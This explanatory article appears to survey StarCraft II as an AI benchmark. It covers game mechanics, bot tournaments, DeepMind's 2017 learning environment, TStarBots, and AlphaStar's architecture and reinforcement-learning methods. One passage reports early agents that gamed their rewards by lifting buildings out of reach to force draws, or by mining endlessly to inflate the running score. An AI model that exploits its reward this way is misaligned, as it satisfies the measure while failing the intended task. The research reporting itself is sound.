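# StarCraft II as a benchmark for AI agents: what wins at the game show and what they leave open

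## The game and why it is hard for a computer player

StarCraft II is a science-fiction real-time strategy (RTS) game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010 as the successor to StarCraft (1998). Players gather resources, build and fight simultaneously instead of taking turns. Most competitive matches are one against one, and professionals play them for prize money. Researchers also use the game to test agents, which are programs that observe the game and choose actions. In 2017 the AI laboratory DeepMind and Blizzard released a research version, which Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues presented in *StarCraft II* (2017) as a harder class of problem than most earlier work had taken on. Two years later DeepMind's agent AlphaStar reached the top league of the public rankings, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement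 learning* (2019). Observers still disagree about what that proved, and to follow the disagreement it helps to know what a player does in a match.

### Ten minutes of one match

In a match between a Terran player and a Zerg player (two of the game's three races), under the rules in force when AlphaStar played, each side starts with one main building and twelve workers next to a field of crystals called minerals. The workers carry minerals back to the main building, and the player spends them as they arrive, at first on more workers at 50 minerals each. The Terran player almost immediately reaches a limit on units. The Terran main building, the Command Center, supports 15 units of "supply", and the twelve workers already use 12. After three more workers, the player can train nothing until a Supply Depot is finished, which costs 100 minerals and makes room for eight more. If the player orders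 the depot five seconds too late, no new worker can be started for five seconds, and every later purchase is slightly delayed.

Within the first minute, the Terran player adds a Barracks, which trains Marines (basic infantry), and a Refinery on a geyser of vespene gas, the second resource. Advanced units require gas, and the buildings that make them unlock in a fixed order called the technology tree. The player needs a Barracks to build a Factory, which makes tanks, and a Factory to build a Starport, which makes aircraft. Moving up the tree quickly gives a player better weapons later in the game but leaves fewer soldiers to fight with until then.

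The next step is to expand. A second Command Center beside a fresh mineral field raises income for the rest of the match, but at its long-standing price of 400 minerals it costs as much as eight Marines, and the Terran player must do without them for the next minute or two. Whether this is safe depends on what the Zerg player is doing, which the fog of war hides, since players see only what lies near their own units and buildings. The Terran player therefore sends a worker across the map to scout. If it finds a second Hatchery (the Zerg main building) and many workers, that suggests a long game. Few workers and an early Spawning Pool, the building that permits Zerglings, suggest that a pack of these cheap, fast fighters is about to arrive.

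By the fifth minute both players are running several bases and the fighting has usually begun. The Terran player may fly eight Marines behind the Zerg mineral line to kill workers while the main army advances elsewhere. The Zerg player may answer with Banelings, which explode and kill soldiers standing close together, so the Terran player has a second or so to spread the Marines out. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses the players' terms "macro" for running the economy and production and "micro" for controlling single units in a fight. Players have to do both at once, and those who watch a battle for twenty seconds often find that their factories have stopped producing.

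A player loses when their last building is destroyed. In practice the loser concedes earlier, typically after losing an army they cannot replace. AlphaStar's matches took about ten minutes, though games can last up to an hour.

Blizzard keeps changing the numbers given in this section. The twelve-worker start dates from 2015, according to PCGamesN's *A new Starcraft 2 patch continues taking wild swings at the meta* (2026). Patch 5.0.16 cut it to eight in 2026 (Blizzard, *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*), and a July patch lowered the Command Center's cost to 300 minerals. Players objected, and on 2 October Marczewski (2026) reported in *Blizzard jednak się opamiętał i cofnął kontrowersyjną zmianę* that the game would return to its state before 5.0.16, while GRYOnline.pl's *Koniec rewolucji w StarCraft 2* reported that Blizzard was withdrawing most of the disputed changes. An agent's result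 is therefore tied to a particular version of the game, which for AlphaStar's ranked matches was balance patch 4.9.3.

### Three races and a circle of strategies

The three races play differently. Terran players train soldiers and vehicles from separate buildings, which they can put almost anywhere. Zerg players hatch nearly everything from larvae at the Hatchery, so they can switch from making workers to making soldiers very quickly, and they use up a worker for each building they make. Protoss players have fewer, more expensive units with shields that recharge. The three races give six possible pairings, and an opening that works in one may fail badly in another.

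No strategy beats all the others, even within a single pairing. A player who rushes, attacking immediately with everything they have, tends to beat one who spends the opening on a second base, because the attack arrives before the new base has made up for the resources spent on it. A player who stays on one base and builds early defences beats the rush, because the attack fails and the attacker has neglected their own economy to launch it. But the player who expands early beats the cautious defender, whose defences go unused, because the expander has far more income by the middle of the match. The three strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but a player who scouts the opponent's choice in time can still adjust.

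Trained agents showed the same pattern. DeepMind describes how early versions of AlphaStar favoured quick, risky rushes, which gave way during training to strategies with stronger economies. In the whole population of agents created during training, the 2019 paper by Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 circles of three agents in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. Nearly all of these circles included at least one agent trained to find weaknesses in others. Only around 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which were meant to play well against everybody. The total is therefore much stronger evidence that narrow specialists are easy to produce and counter than that strong all-round agents beat each other in circles.

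### Four difficulties

In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, but a StarCraft II player sees only small parts of the map at a time. An enemy building that is no longer in view stays on the screen as it last looked, even if it has since changed or been destroyed. The best purchase three minutes into a game depends on what the opponent has out of view, so the player has to guess. An agent needs some form of memory because the current screen doesn't show everything its scout saw a minute ago.

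**Simultaneous action in real time.** In chess, the position doesn't change while a player decides on a move. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues point out in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software* that a real-time strategy (RTS) game continues even if the player does nothing, and that a player can give orders to hundreds of units at once. At the usual competitive speed, StarCraft II updates 22.4 times a second, or about once every 45 milliseconds, and the opponent can act while the player is still deciding.

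**Delayed consequences.** In a ten-minute game, which runs for 13,440 updates at 22.4 a second, a player issues thousands of commands but gets only one result, at the end. With 50 minerals in the first minute, for example, a player can buy either a worker, which earns back its price in about a minute and is profit from then on, or a Marine, which may be just enough to stop an attack at minute two. The right choice may not be clear until the armies meet much later, and by then the player has made so many other choices that the result is weak evidence about this one. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Chess has it too, but a chess game usually ends in well under a hundred moves a side.

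In StarCraft II, AlphaStar has far more possible actions to choose from than a chess or Go player. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and the first player in Go can choose from 361 points on an empty standard board. AlphaStar has approximately 10^26 possible choices at each step, according to Vinyals and colleagues. DeepMind's earlier post gives the same figure as an average.

The number of possible actions comes from the way an AlphaStar action breaks into parts. The agent chooses one of several hundred action types (move, attack, build and so on), any subset of its own units to carry it out, and a target, which is either a unit or a point on a 256 by 256 grid. It also chooses whether to queue the order behind earlier ones, whether to repeat it, and how long to wait before observing the game again. The paper lists these parts without multiplying them out, but the total can be roughly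 estimated. With 300 action types, 65,536 target points and two queue settings, there are about 39 million combinations. Sixty units have 2^60 subsets, or roughly 10^18. Multiplying the two gives about 4.5 × 10^25, which is close to the published figure before counting repeats and waiting times.

Nearly all of the action space's size comes from the freedom to select any subset of units in one step. Whether an agent has that freedom depends on the interface, the rules for what it may see and do. The 2017 interface imitated a mouse, so an agent had to drag a rectangle to select a group, as a human does. Vinyals and colleagues put that interface's action space at about 10^8. On a 64 by 64 grid, the two corners of a rectangle allow about 17 million combinations, so dragging accounts for a good part of the total. AlphaStar played the same game with 10^26 possible actions, 18 orders of magnitude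 more. Scientific American contrasts that number with the limited moves of a chess piece. The contrast is real, but it depends partly on a design decision at DeepMind.

The figure also overstates the difficulty because many of the 10^26 choices are practically the same. Sending 59 Marines to a spot instead of 60, or sending them to the neighbouring point on the grid, rarely matters. The 2019 paper notes that distinct actions can lead to similar or even identical behaviour. There are still too many options to try one by one. Programs for chess and Go get much of their strength from search, in which they play out moves and replies on an exact copy of the position. A StarCraft II agent has no exact copy because the fog hides part of the position, and AlphaStar did not use search.

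### Three ways of learning

The opponents built into StarCraft II follow rules that programmers wrote. The agents that made the game famous in AI research learned most of their play, using some mixture of three methods. Each method trains a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers.

Imitation learning trains a network to predict what human players did in recorded games. The network receives a situation from a recording and assigns a probability to every possible action, and training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the action the human took. The method needs many recordings, and the network copies people's mistakes along with their skill.

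In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent plays and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The natural reward in StarCraft II is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given once, at the end of the game. The 2017 release also offered a running score that counts resources, units and buildings. This score gives feedback far more often but is only loosely related to winning.

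Self-play means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent is always about as good as the learner and no human players are needed. A known flaw is that, in a game where strategies counter one another in a circle, the agent may keep learning to beat its last version until it returns to the strategy it began with.

### Measuring speed and skill

Actions per minute (APM) is the usual measure of how fast a player gives commands. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues put the ordinary human range at 30 to 300, rising roughly with skill, with professionals often spiking above 500. APM counts commands whether or not they achieve anything. In the figures DeepMind published from its first matches, the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch averaged 678 and his team-mate Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz averaged 390, but DeepMind added a note that Wünsch's habit of holding down rapid-fire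 keys had inflated his number. The game therefore also reports effective actions per minute, which is meant to leave out commands that achieve nothing. Neither measure captures how precise each action is, which matters a good deal when one of the players is a machine.

Anyone can play ranked matches on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, which finds opponents of similar strength. Its public ranking system, the ladder, divides players into seven leagues: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster. A player's league is based on a match-making rating (MMR), which goes up with wins and down with losses. In 2019 a rating above 3,500 put a player in the top 22%, and Wünsch's rating was about 6,336. DeepMind placed the built-in "Elite" opponent at around Gold level, so beating it is little evidence that an agent can play at a professional level.

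MMR is a relative of the Elo rating from chess. Elo turns the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected chance is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

If A is rated 1,800 and B 1,600, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, A's probability of winning is P = 1/1.316, or about 76%. After the game, each rating changes in proportion to how far the result was from the prediction. With the common step size of 32 points, A gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

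The chess formula doesn't give the right chance of winning for a gap in StarCraft ratings. The model that Blizzard gave DeepMind uses a bell curve and a wider scale. It puts the chance of winning at approximately Φ(gap/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player with a lead of 200 points therefore has about a 64% chance of winning, and needs a lead of about 400 to reach 76%. To compare its agents with each other, DeepMind used the Elo formula with e (about 2.718) in place of 10, so the same gap implies a different chance of winning there too.

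| Rating gap | Chess Elo | Battle.net MMR | DeepMind's internal Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| 200 | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| 400 | 91% | 76% | 73% |
| 800 | 99% | 92% | 88% |

All three formulas give each player a single number, which implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The circle of strategies violates this assumption. Suppose three agents form a ring in which each beats the next 70% of the time. If they play one another equally often, each wins half its games and all three get the same rating, so any of the formulas gives even odds for every pairing, when the real odds are 70 to 30. On the ladder this matters little, because a player meets many opponents with different styles and the errors mostly average out. It matters much more when somebody builds an opponent to beat one particular agent, since an agent with a high rating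 can still lose to such an opponent.

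## How StarCraft became a test for AI, 2003 to 2018

In 2003, six years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Michael Buro of the University of Alberta presented a short conference paper that proposed real-time strategy (RTS) games as a research problem. Buro and Furtak made the full argument in *RTS Games and Real–Time AI Research*. In classic board games, most moves affect the whole position, so a program that works through enough of them can outdo human planning. An RTS player gives many small orders, very few of which matter alone. A program therefore has to plan in larger steps, such as "take the mine in the centre", and turn them into orders while the opponent acts against it.

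Their example comes from Warcraft II, an earlier Blizzard game. On one map, trees seal each player into a corner and a gold mine lies in the middle. Human players soon see that they must cut their way out and claim the mine. The computer player started chopping only after its own gold had run out, and it lost.

Buro and Furtak expected work on RTS games to drive progress in planning in real time, acting on guesses about hidden parts of the map, reasoning about terrain and timing, managing resources and cooperating with allies. They considered slow learning one of the worst failings of existing programs, since a person needs only a couple of games to find an opponent's weakness. They also saw a good chance of building a strong system "within a couple of years", which proved far too optimistic.

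Game companies didn't let outside programs connect to their games, so Buro's group wrote a free RTS engine called ORTS. According to Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, the university hosted contests on it from 2006 to 2009.

### Bots against bots

In 2009, the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI) gave researchers access to a commercial game, Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the first StarCraft. BWAPI's developers reverse-engineered the game, and their interface reads and writes its memory while it runs. A bot can send orders to each of its units separately, without using a mouse or moving a camera.

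Ben Weber of the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran the first StarCraft AI tournament in 2010 at the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Digital Entertainment (AIIDE). It drew 26 entrants in four events. Two were small battles, one was a simplified game without fog of war, and the main event was the full game of Brood War. Someone had to start every game by hand on two laptops, so there was time for only about 60 games in a knockout format. Critics objected that the result depended too much on the pairings.

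David Churchill and Buro took over the tournament in 2011 and dropped the smaller events. Software now started the games, every bot played every other 30 times, and entrants had to let the organisers publish their code. From 2012, bots could save files between rounds and so draw on earlier games against the same opponent. By 2017 the tournament had grown to 28 bots and 41,580 games. Čertický and colleagues describe two other annual contests. The one at the Computational Intelligence in Games conference kept its maps secret so that bots couldn't rely on map knowledge written in advance, and the Student StarCraft AI Tournament streamed its games live.

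Programmers hand-coded most of the winning bots' play. Overmind, which a large team at Berkeley entered in 2010, defended its base until it had Mutalisks (fast Zerg flyers) and then picked off undefended units. It steered the flyers with potential fields, which give each point on the map a pull or push that moves units towards targets and away from danger. Overmind won the main event but did not return in 2011. Its makers said early attacks by any of the three races easily beat it, and they didn't want to publish the code.

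UAlbertaBot, the Alberta group's own entry, used a very simple attack in 2011. It collected a set number of Zealots, the basic Protoss foot soldiers, and kept sending them at the enemy base without ever retreating. For 2012 the group added a combat simulator that estimated the outcome of each fight, and the bot attacked or withdrew accordingly. The new version also chose among three openings with a formula called UCB-1, which in its usual form gives each opening the score

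w/n + √(2 ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the bot has tried the opening, w is the number of wins with it, and N is the number of games so far. The first term favours openings that have won and the second favours those with few trials. Suppose that after 20 games against one opponent the Zealot rush has won 7 of 10, and the other two openings have won 2 of 5 each. The rush scores 0.70 + 0.77 = 1.47 and the others score 0.40 + 1.09 = 1.49, so the bot tries one of the weaker openings next.

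UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% to 68.6% during the tournament, but Churchill thinks it would have finished second instead of third if it had rushed every time. Its other two openings were poorly written, and it lost games while learning to avoid them. The same kind of learning helped in 2017. Iron, which did no learning, led for most of that tournament, but ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which adjusted their choice of strategy, overtook it around round 85 of 110.

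A bot's win rate in a tournament depends heavily on which other bots enter. In 2011, none of the top three bots beat both of the others. Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game*, ran a new tournament among 15 leading bots dating from 2012 to 2015. The 2014 version of IceBot won 87% of its games against other 2014 bots but only 47% against bots from other years.

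### Bots against people

Kim and colleagues also asked 45 people, a third of them experts, to play against 18 of the bots, for 270 games in all. After each game, the players rated the bot on seven criteria, including its combat decisions, build order and unit control. Most of the 2015 entries ranked highest in the tournament among bots, so the field had improved by the usual measure, but the human players saw little progress over the five years.

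Strong players had faced the bots before, in exhibition matches at AIIDE in 2010 and 2012. The best-known match took place at Sejong University in Seoul on 31 October 2017, when Song Byung-gu, who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007, played one game against each of four bots. Song beat all four (Lee, 2017, *AI still has long way to go*). The university's own MJ Bot lasted about ten minutes, while ZZZKBot, the Norwegian bot TSCMOO and Facebook's CherryPi each lost in under six.

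The bots were fast enough. BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* put the Norwegian bot at 19,000 actions per minute and top human players at up to 600. Even if only a small share of the bot's actions were useful, it would still do more than a person can.

Song told Lee that the bots played in stereotyped ways and made poor decisions in combat. In an interview quoted by Digital Trends, he said professionals start a fight only when their army and control give them a chance of winning. The BBC reported that he blamed the bots' defeat on excessive caution. Kyung-Joong Kim, who led the MJ Bot team, said his bot followed a script and couldn't make decisions in real time. It had already lost most of its practice games against 20 human players. Four games are a small sample, but three defeats in under six minutes and the earlier practice losses leave little doubt that the bots were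 weaker than Song.

A year later, hand-written bots were still ahead of learned ones. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* reports that the winners of the 2018 AIIDE tournament had coded their bot's strategies by hand and finished ahead of two teams that used more modern machine learning. Churchill told the magazine that bots could beat some amateurs, but he said of the top professionals, "We aren't even close."

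### The 2017 learning environment

DeepMind and Blizzard wanted agents to learn the game under conditions closer to a human player's. In 2017, Vinyals and colleagues released the companies' StarCraft II Learning Environment, which gives an agent two stacks of grids, called feature layers, instead of the picture on the screen. Each grid in a stack covers the same area and records one property, such as terrain height or a unit's type, owner or remaining health. One stack covers the whole map coarsely, and the other covers the part under the camera in detail. Unit types appear only in the detailed stack, so an agent has to move the camera to see what an army consists of.

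Each action combines a type with any settings and target it needs, so the agent can move its selected units in one step, where a person presses a key and then clicks. AlphaStar's actions later took the same form. There are about 300 action types, and at each step the agent receives a list of those it can currently use. DeepMind's agents acted once every eight game updates, or about 180 times a minute. The game waited while they computed, so they did not have to play in real time. The release also included a "raw" interface that, much like BWAPI, lists the visible units and accepts separate orders for each. Vinyals and colleagues considered it cheating to use this interface in any comparison with people.

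For imitation learning, "StarCraft II: A New Challenge for Reinforcement Learning" used 800,000 recorded games from the public ladder, fewer than 1% of them at Master level. A network trained on these games picked the winner 65% of the time from the position at 15 minutes, but did no better than chance in the first two minutes. It correctly predicted the type of the player's next action about 38% of the time. That is modest, since always guessing a camera movement would match 43% of human actions, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the network also had to predict when the player would do nothing.

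The release also contained seven mini-games, small maps that each isolate one part of the game and award points during play. Vinyals and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three network designs on them, with 100 runs for each design, and compared the scores with those of a novice (a DeepMind game tester) and a Grandmaster-league player. The table gives average scores, with the best run of any design in the last column.

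| Mini-game | Task | Random actions | Novice | Grandmaster | Best trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | Walk one Marine to a marked spot | 1 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| CollectMineralShards | Pick up scattered minerals with two Marines | 17 | 133 | 177 | 104 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | Search a map and kill what is there | 4 | 46 | 61 | 49 |
| DefeatRoaches | Beat four Roaches (armoured Zerg units) with nine Marines | 1 | 41 | 215 | 101 |
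| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | Fight a mix that includes exploding units | 23 | 729 | 727 | 96 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Build up an economy | 12 | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 |
| BuildMarines | Build the base needed to train Marines, then train them | under 1 | 138 | 133 | 6 |

The agents came close to the grandmaster only at walking to a beacon. They beat the novice in two of the combat games but did badly in BuildMarines, which requires several steps (workers, depots, Barracks) before the first point. The best of many untrained networks scored 8 there, slightly more than the best trained agent. Each set of human scores comes from one person, and the novice outscored the grandmaster in two games, so small gaps between an agent and a human mean little.

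In the full game, with Terran on both sides, the agents never won against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful of the agents rewarded only for the result used the Terran ability to lift buildings and move them out of reach, so games lasted until the 30-minute limit and ended in a draw. Agents rewarded with the game's running score mostly kept their first workers mining and built nothing, because every mineral collected raises the score.

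Mini-game scores improved quickly after that. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018) added a component that relates parts of the scene to one another, and its agent beat the grandmaster's score in four of the seven mini-games. Vinyals and colleagues had called the mini-games "unit tests" that an agent should pass before it has a chance at the full game, but passing them did not produce an agent that could play a whole match.

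### Beating the built-in AI

StarCraft II's built-in AI has ten levels, and the top three cheat by seeing the whole map or receiving extra resources. New players usually need several hours of experience with real-time strategy games to beat even the third level, "Medium", according to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021). Vinyals and colleagues warned that all ten levels follow hand-written rules, so their strategies are narrow and easy to exploit.

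In September 2018 the Chinese company Tencent reported two agents that could beat all ten levels of the game's built-in AI. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) restricted the game to Zerg against Zerg on a single map and used the raw interface to give each unit its own orders. It replaced the game's huge set of possible actions with 165 "macro actions" written by hand. The macro action for a Spawning Pool, for example, picks a worker at random, finds a legal site and places the building. Other rules encoded the technology tree and made wounded units retreat. Of the 165 macro actions, 100 sent troops from one zone of the map to another, and the team cut these to three for the experiments, leaving 68 macro actions in total.

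TStarBot1 learned to choose a macro action about every two seconds. Its only reward was the result of the game. It trained for one to two days against six of the ten difficulty levels of the game's built-in AI, using one GPU and 3,840 CPUs. TStarBot2 followed expert rules and did no learning.

| Built-in opponent | Random macro actions | TStarBot1 (learned) | TStarBot2 (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
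| Level 1, Very Easy | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Level 7, Elite (no cheating) | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| Level 8, sees the whole map | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Level 9, extra resources | 0% | 97% | 98% |
| Level 10, Cheat Insane | 0% | 81% | 90% |

Macro actions chosen at random hardly ever won, as the random column shows, so learning contributed a great deal. But without these hand-written actions, TStarBot1 would have faced the problem that DeepMind's agents had failed to solve a year earlier, and the hand-written TStarBot2 did at least as well at every level.

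TStarBot2 had the better record against the built-in AI, but it lost every game against TStarBot1. TStarBot1 rushed with Zerglings, and TStarBot2 had no rule for stopping a rush.

In informal games against human players in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, well below professional level, TStarBot1 won 2 and lost 9, while TStarBot2 won 2 and lost 7. TStarBot1 lost consistently once a player had noticed that it tended to use the Zergling rush. Sun and colleagues attributed this partly to training against opponents with so few strategies, and suggested self-play as a remedy for later work.

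## How AlphaStar learned to play

AlphaStar learned much of its skill through self-play, the remedy that Sun and colleagues had suggested. But after the 2017 release, DeepMind found that even an improved form of self-play failed to produce strong agents by itself. The successful system used a network that could issue almost any order without hand-written macro actions. It first learned from nearly a million human games, then trained in a league where some opponents' only role was to find weaknesses.

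DeepMind built two versions of AlphaStar. The preliminary version played only Protoss and faced two professionals in December 2018. Its successor, which Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019, plays all three races with a separate network for each. From here on, "AlphaStar" means the successor unless otherwise noted.

### From a list of units to one order

At each step, AlphaStar's network receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, position, health and current orders of each. The list leaves out enemy units hidden by the fog of war, and it contains little more than owner and position for visible enemies outside the agent's camera view. The network also receives a 128 by 128 grid of the map, which records properties such as terrain height and visibility, and single numbers such as the agent's current mineral count and the time.

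A list of units is awkward for a neural network because its length keeps changing and its order means nothing. AlphaStar processes it with a transformer, the type of network also used in today's language models. The transformer turns each unit into a vector (a row of numbers), then repeatedly updates each vector with a weighted average of information from all the others. This calculation works for five units or five hundred. The weights depend on the units' properties, so a Marine's vector can take much of its information from a Baneling rolling towards it and almost none from a worker across the map.

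The transformer receives positions only as numbers, while the map is a grid. To connect the two, AlphaStar copies a shortened version of each unit's vector onto the map at the unit's location. Vinyals and colleagues call this a scatter connection. The shortened vector has 32 numbers, according to Yekun's (2019) notes on the system's design, *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II*. A convolutional network, the standard type for images, then processes the map with the unit vectors added.

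The network condenses the units, the map and the single numbers into one vector and passes it to a long short-term memory (LSTM). An LSTM carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns which to keep and which to overwrite. If a scout finds an early Spawning Pool and then dies, the LSTM can retain information about what it found. AlphaStar's LSTM has three layers of 384 hidden units each.

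DeepMind's later work raises some doubt about how much this memory contributes. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on recorded games, using an improved version of the same network. Most of their results come from agents with no memory. The project's best agents won 90% of games against AlphaStar's original imitation agent. Agents may need less memory because the observations already include things a person would have to remember or work out, such as a visible enemy's armour upgrades.

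The network builds its action one part at a time. Suppose a Terran agent wants six Marines to attack a Hatchery. It first chooses the action type, "attack". It then chooses how long to wait before observing the game again, whether to queue the order, which units should carry it out, and finally the target. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so the network picks targets that make sense for an attack by those six Marines. In symbols, the probability of the whole action is

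P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(queue | type, delay) × P(units | earlier choices) × P(target | earlier choices),

where the bar means "given".

AlphaStar chooses units with a pointer network, because a network with a fixed set of outputs can't select from a changing list. The pointer network scores every unit in the current list and picks one at random, with higher-scoring units more likely to be picked. It then repeats this up to 64 times, with the units already picked as an additional input.

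Because the network builds each action in stages, it can give a probability to any of the 10^26 possible actions by computing about 100,000 scores each time it acts. These scores cover 300 action types, 64 passes over a list of 512 units, and 65,536 target points.

The delay also reduces the number of steps in a game. An average recorded game lasts about 11 minutes, or 15,000 game updates. As Mathieu and colleagues explain, keeping only the moments when the player acted makes the sequence about 12 times shorter, around 1,250 steps, and AlphaStar's training data had a similar form. But an agent that has chosen to wait half a second can't react to anything that happens in that time.

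Vinyals and colleagues tested the network's parts by adding them one after another, training each version only by imitation, and measuring how often it beat the built-in Elite opponent.

| Network | Win rate against Elite |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| + choice of delay | 7% |
| + pointer network | 36% |
| + transformer | 71% |
| + scatter connections | 87% |

The gain from each part depends on the order in which the team added the parts, so the table doesn't rank them by importance. It does show that the design of the network mattered a great deal. DeepMind had 800,000 recorded games in 2017, almost as many as AlphaStar used, so a shortage of games can't have been the main obstacle.

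The interface had also changed since 2017. AlphaStar uses a version of the raw interface, with a camera added. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that this leaves a much smaller space to explore and makes reinforcement learning easier. This can be true even though the raw interface has 10^26 possible actions per step, against 10^8 for the mouse-like interface, because it needs fewer correct steps in a row. With a mouse, an agent must learn to select the right units in one step and command them in the next, and a good command to a badly selected group achieves nothing.

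### Imitating 971,000 games

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. The network predicts each part of the human's action in turn, and the usual measure of error is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the human's choice. The error is 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01, so training changes the network most where it gave the human's choice a very low probability.

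However, people facing the same position do different things. In the first minute, a player planning a rush and a player planning a long economic game have almost identical bases. A network given only the position can at best learn that, say, 30% of players build an early Barracks and 70% don't. When it plays, it may start one plan and continue with another.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore gave the network a summary of the human player's strategy in that game, which they call the statistic z. It contains the first 20 buildings and units in the order the player made them, and a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. Even at the one-minute mark, z shows whether the player later built aircraft, so the network can learn what the opening of an air strategy looks like. In 10% of cases the team set z to zero, so the network also learned to play without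 this summary.

After training, an operator can give the network the z of any human game, and it will tend to follow the plan used in that game. With z set to zero, the network chooses its own plan. DeepMind used this setting for the ranked matches against people.

The team then trained the network further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss against Protoss, this raised its win rate against Elite from 87% to 96%. On the public ladder, the imitation agents' average rating was 3,699, higher than 84% of human players. Players needed a rating of 3,500 to be included in the original training data, so the agents were only about as good as the weaker players they copied, even after the extra training on games by much stronger ones.

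The preliminary version's imitation agent had reached about Gold level, and even that surprised some observers. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan (2019) wrote that he had expected imitation to need more human games than Blizzard could supply. He pointed out that a game of Go has at most 200 to 250 moves, while StarCraft has thousands of decision points. Errors add up over a long game. After one mistake, an imitator may be in a position that few people in the recordings reached, which makes another mistake more likely.

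A network that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has about a 13% chance of getting through 200 moves without one, and about a 3.5 in a million chance of getting through 1,250 steps. This calculation is probably too pessimistic for StarCraft, where many mistakes do little harm. A worker sent to the wrong mineral patch still brings back minerals, while one bad move in Go can lose a large group of stones.

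### Learning from wins and losses

AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning in games against other agents. The main reward was the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and it was not reduced for long games.

A single result after more than a thousand steps gives very little information about any one step. AlphaStar therefore trains a second output, the value function V, to predict the final reward from the current situation. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so, ignoring draws, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to V = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the agent then wins, the result is 0.8 better than predicted, and training makes the actions that led to it more likely. A win from V = 0.9 is only 0.1 better than predicted, so it changes the agent much less. Researchers call this method actor–critic, where the actor is the policy, which chooses actions, and the critic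 is the value function.

During training, AlphaStar's value function also receives the opponent's observations. Suppose the agent attacks in two games that look the same from its side. In one, the enemy base is nearly empty and the attack wins; in the other, ten tanks are waiting and it loses. A value function limited to the agent's observations would predict 0 both times, and the results would differ from the prediction by +1 and −1 regardless of how well the agent carried out the attack. With both players' observations, it might predict +0.8 and −0.8, which reduces the size of each error to 0.2. The policy never receives the hidden information, and the agent doesn't need the value function to play a match, which is presumably why only 55 million of the system's 139 million parameters are needed during play.

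Vinyals and colleagues tested this by training Protoss agents against a fixed set of ten opponents from early in the league. Agents won 82% of games when the value function had both views in training and 22% when it had one. This made more difference than any other part of the learning algorithm they tested. However, the test measures how well agents learn to beat opponents they practise against, not how well they play against new ones.

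### Learning from slightly old games

Each agent played thousands of games in parallel and sent the records to a central learner, which used every record twice. By the time the learner processed a game, the network had changed, so the actions in the record came from an older version of it. AlphaStar combined three methods to learn from such games.

V-trace, an existing method, corrects for the difference between the two policies. It compares how likely each of them is to take the recorded action:

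ρ = min(current probability / old probability, 1).

Suppose the old policy attacked in a certain situation 10% of the time and the current one attacks 5% of the time. Attacks are then twice as common in the old records as they would be now, so V-trace gives them half weight. If the current policy has become more likely to attack, the ratio of its probability to the old one exceeds 1, and V-trace caps it at 1 so that no single record has too much influence.

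The correction becomes a problem over many steps because V-trace weights later events by the product of the ratios. In StarCraft the ratios shrink even when behaviour hardly changes. Attacking with 59 Marines instead of 60 counts as a different action, so the old and current policies can play almost identically and still assign quite different probabilities to the recorded action. Vinyals and colleagues reduced the problem by treating the action type, the delay and the remaining parts of the action as independent and correcting them separately. If each of these three has a ratio of 0.8, the whole action has a ratio of about 0.51. After five such steps, a joint correction leaves less than 4% of the later signal, while separate corrections leave 33% for each part.

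For the value function, the team used temporal difference learning, or TD(λ), with no correction for old policies. At each step the value function learns to predict the target

G(t) = r(t) + (1 − λ) × V(t+1) + λ × G(t+1),

where r(t) is the reward at step t, V(t+1) is the value estimate at the next step, G(t+1) is the next step's target, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, each estimate learns only from the next one, so news of a win travels back through the game very slowly. With λ = 1, each estimate learns from the final result, which is unbiased but very noisy, since a strong position that the agent later throws away counts as a loss. Values in between mix the two. Leaving out the correction introduces some bias, because the estimates partly describe an older policy. In return, the result of the game reaches early positions instead of fading on the way.

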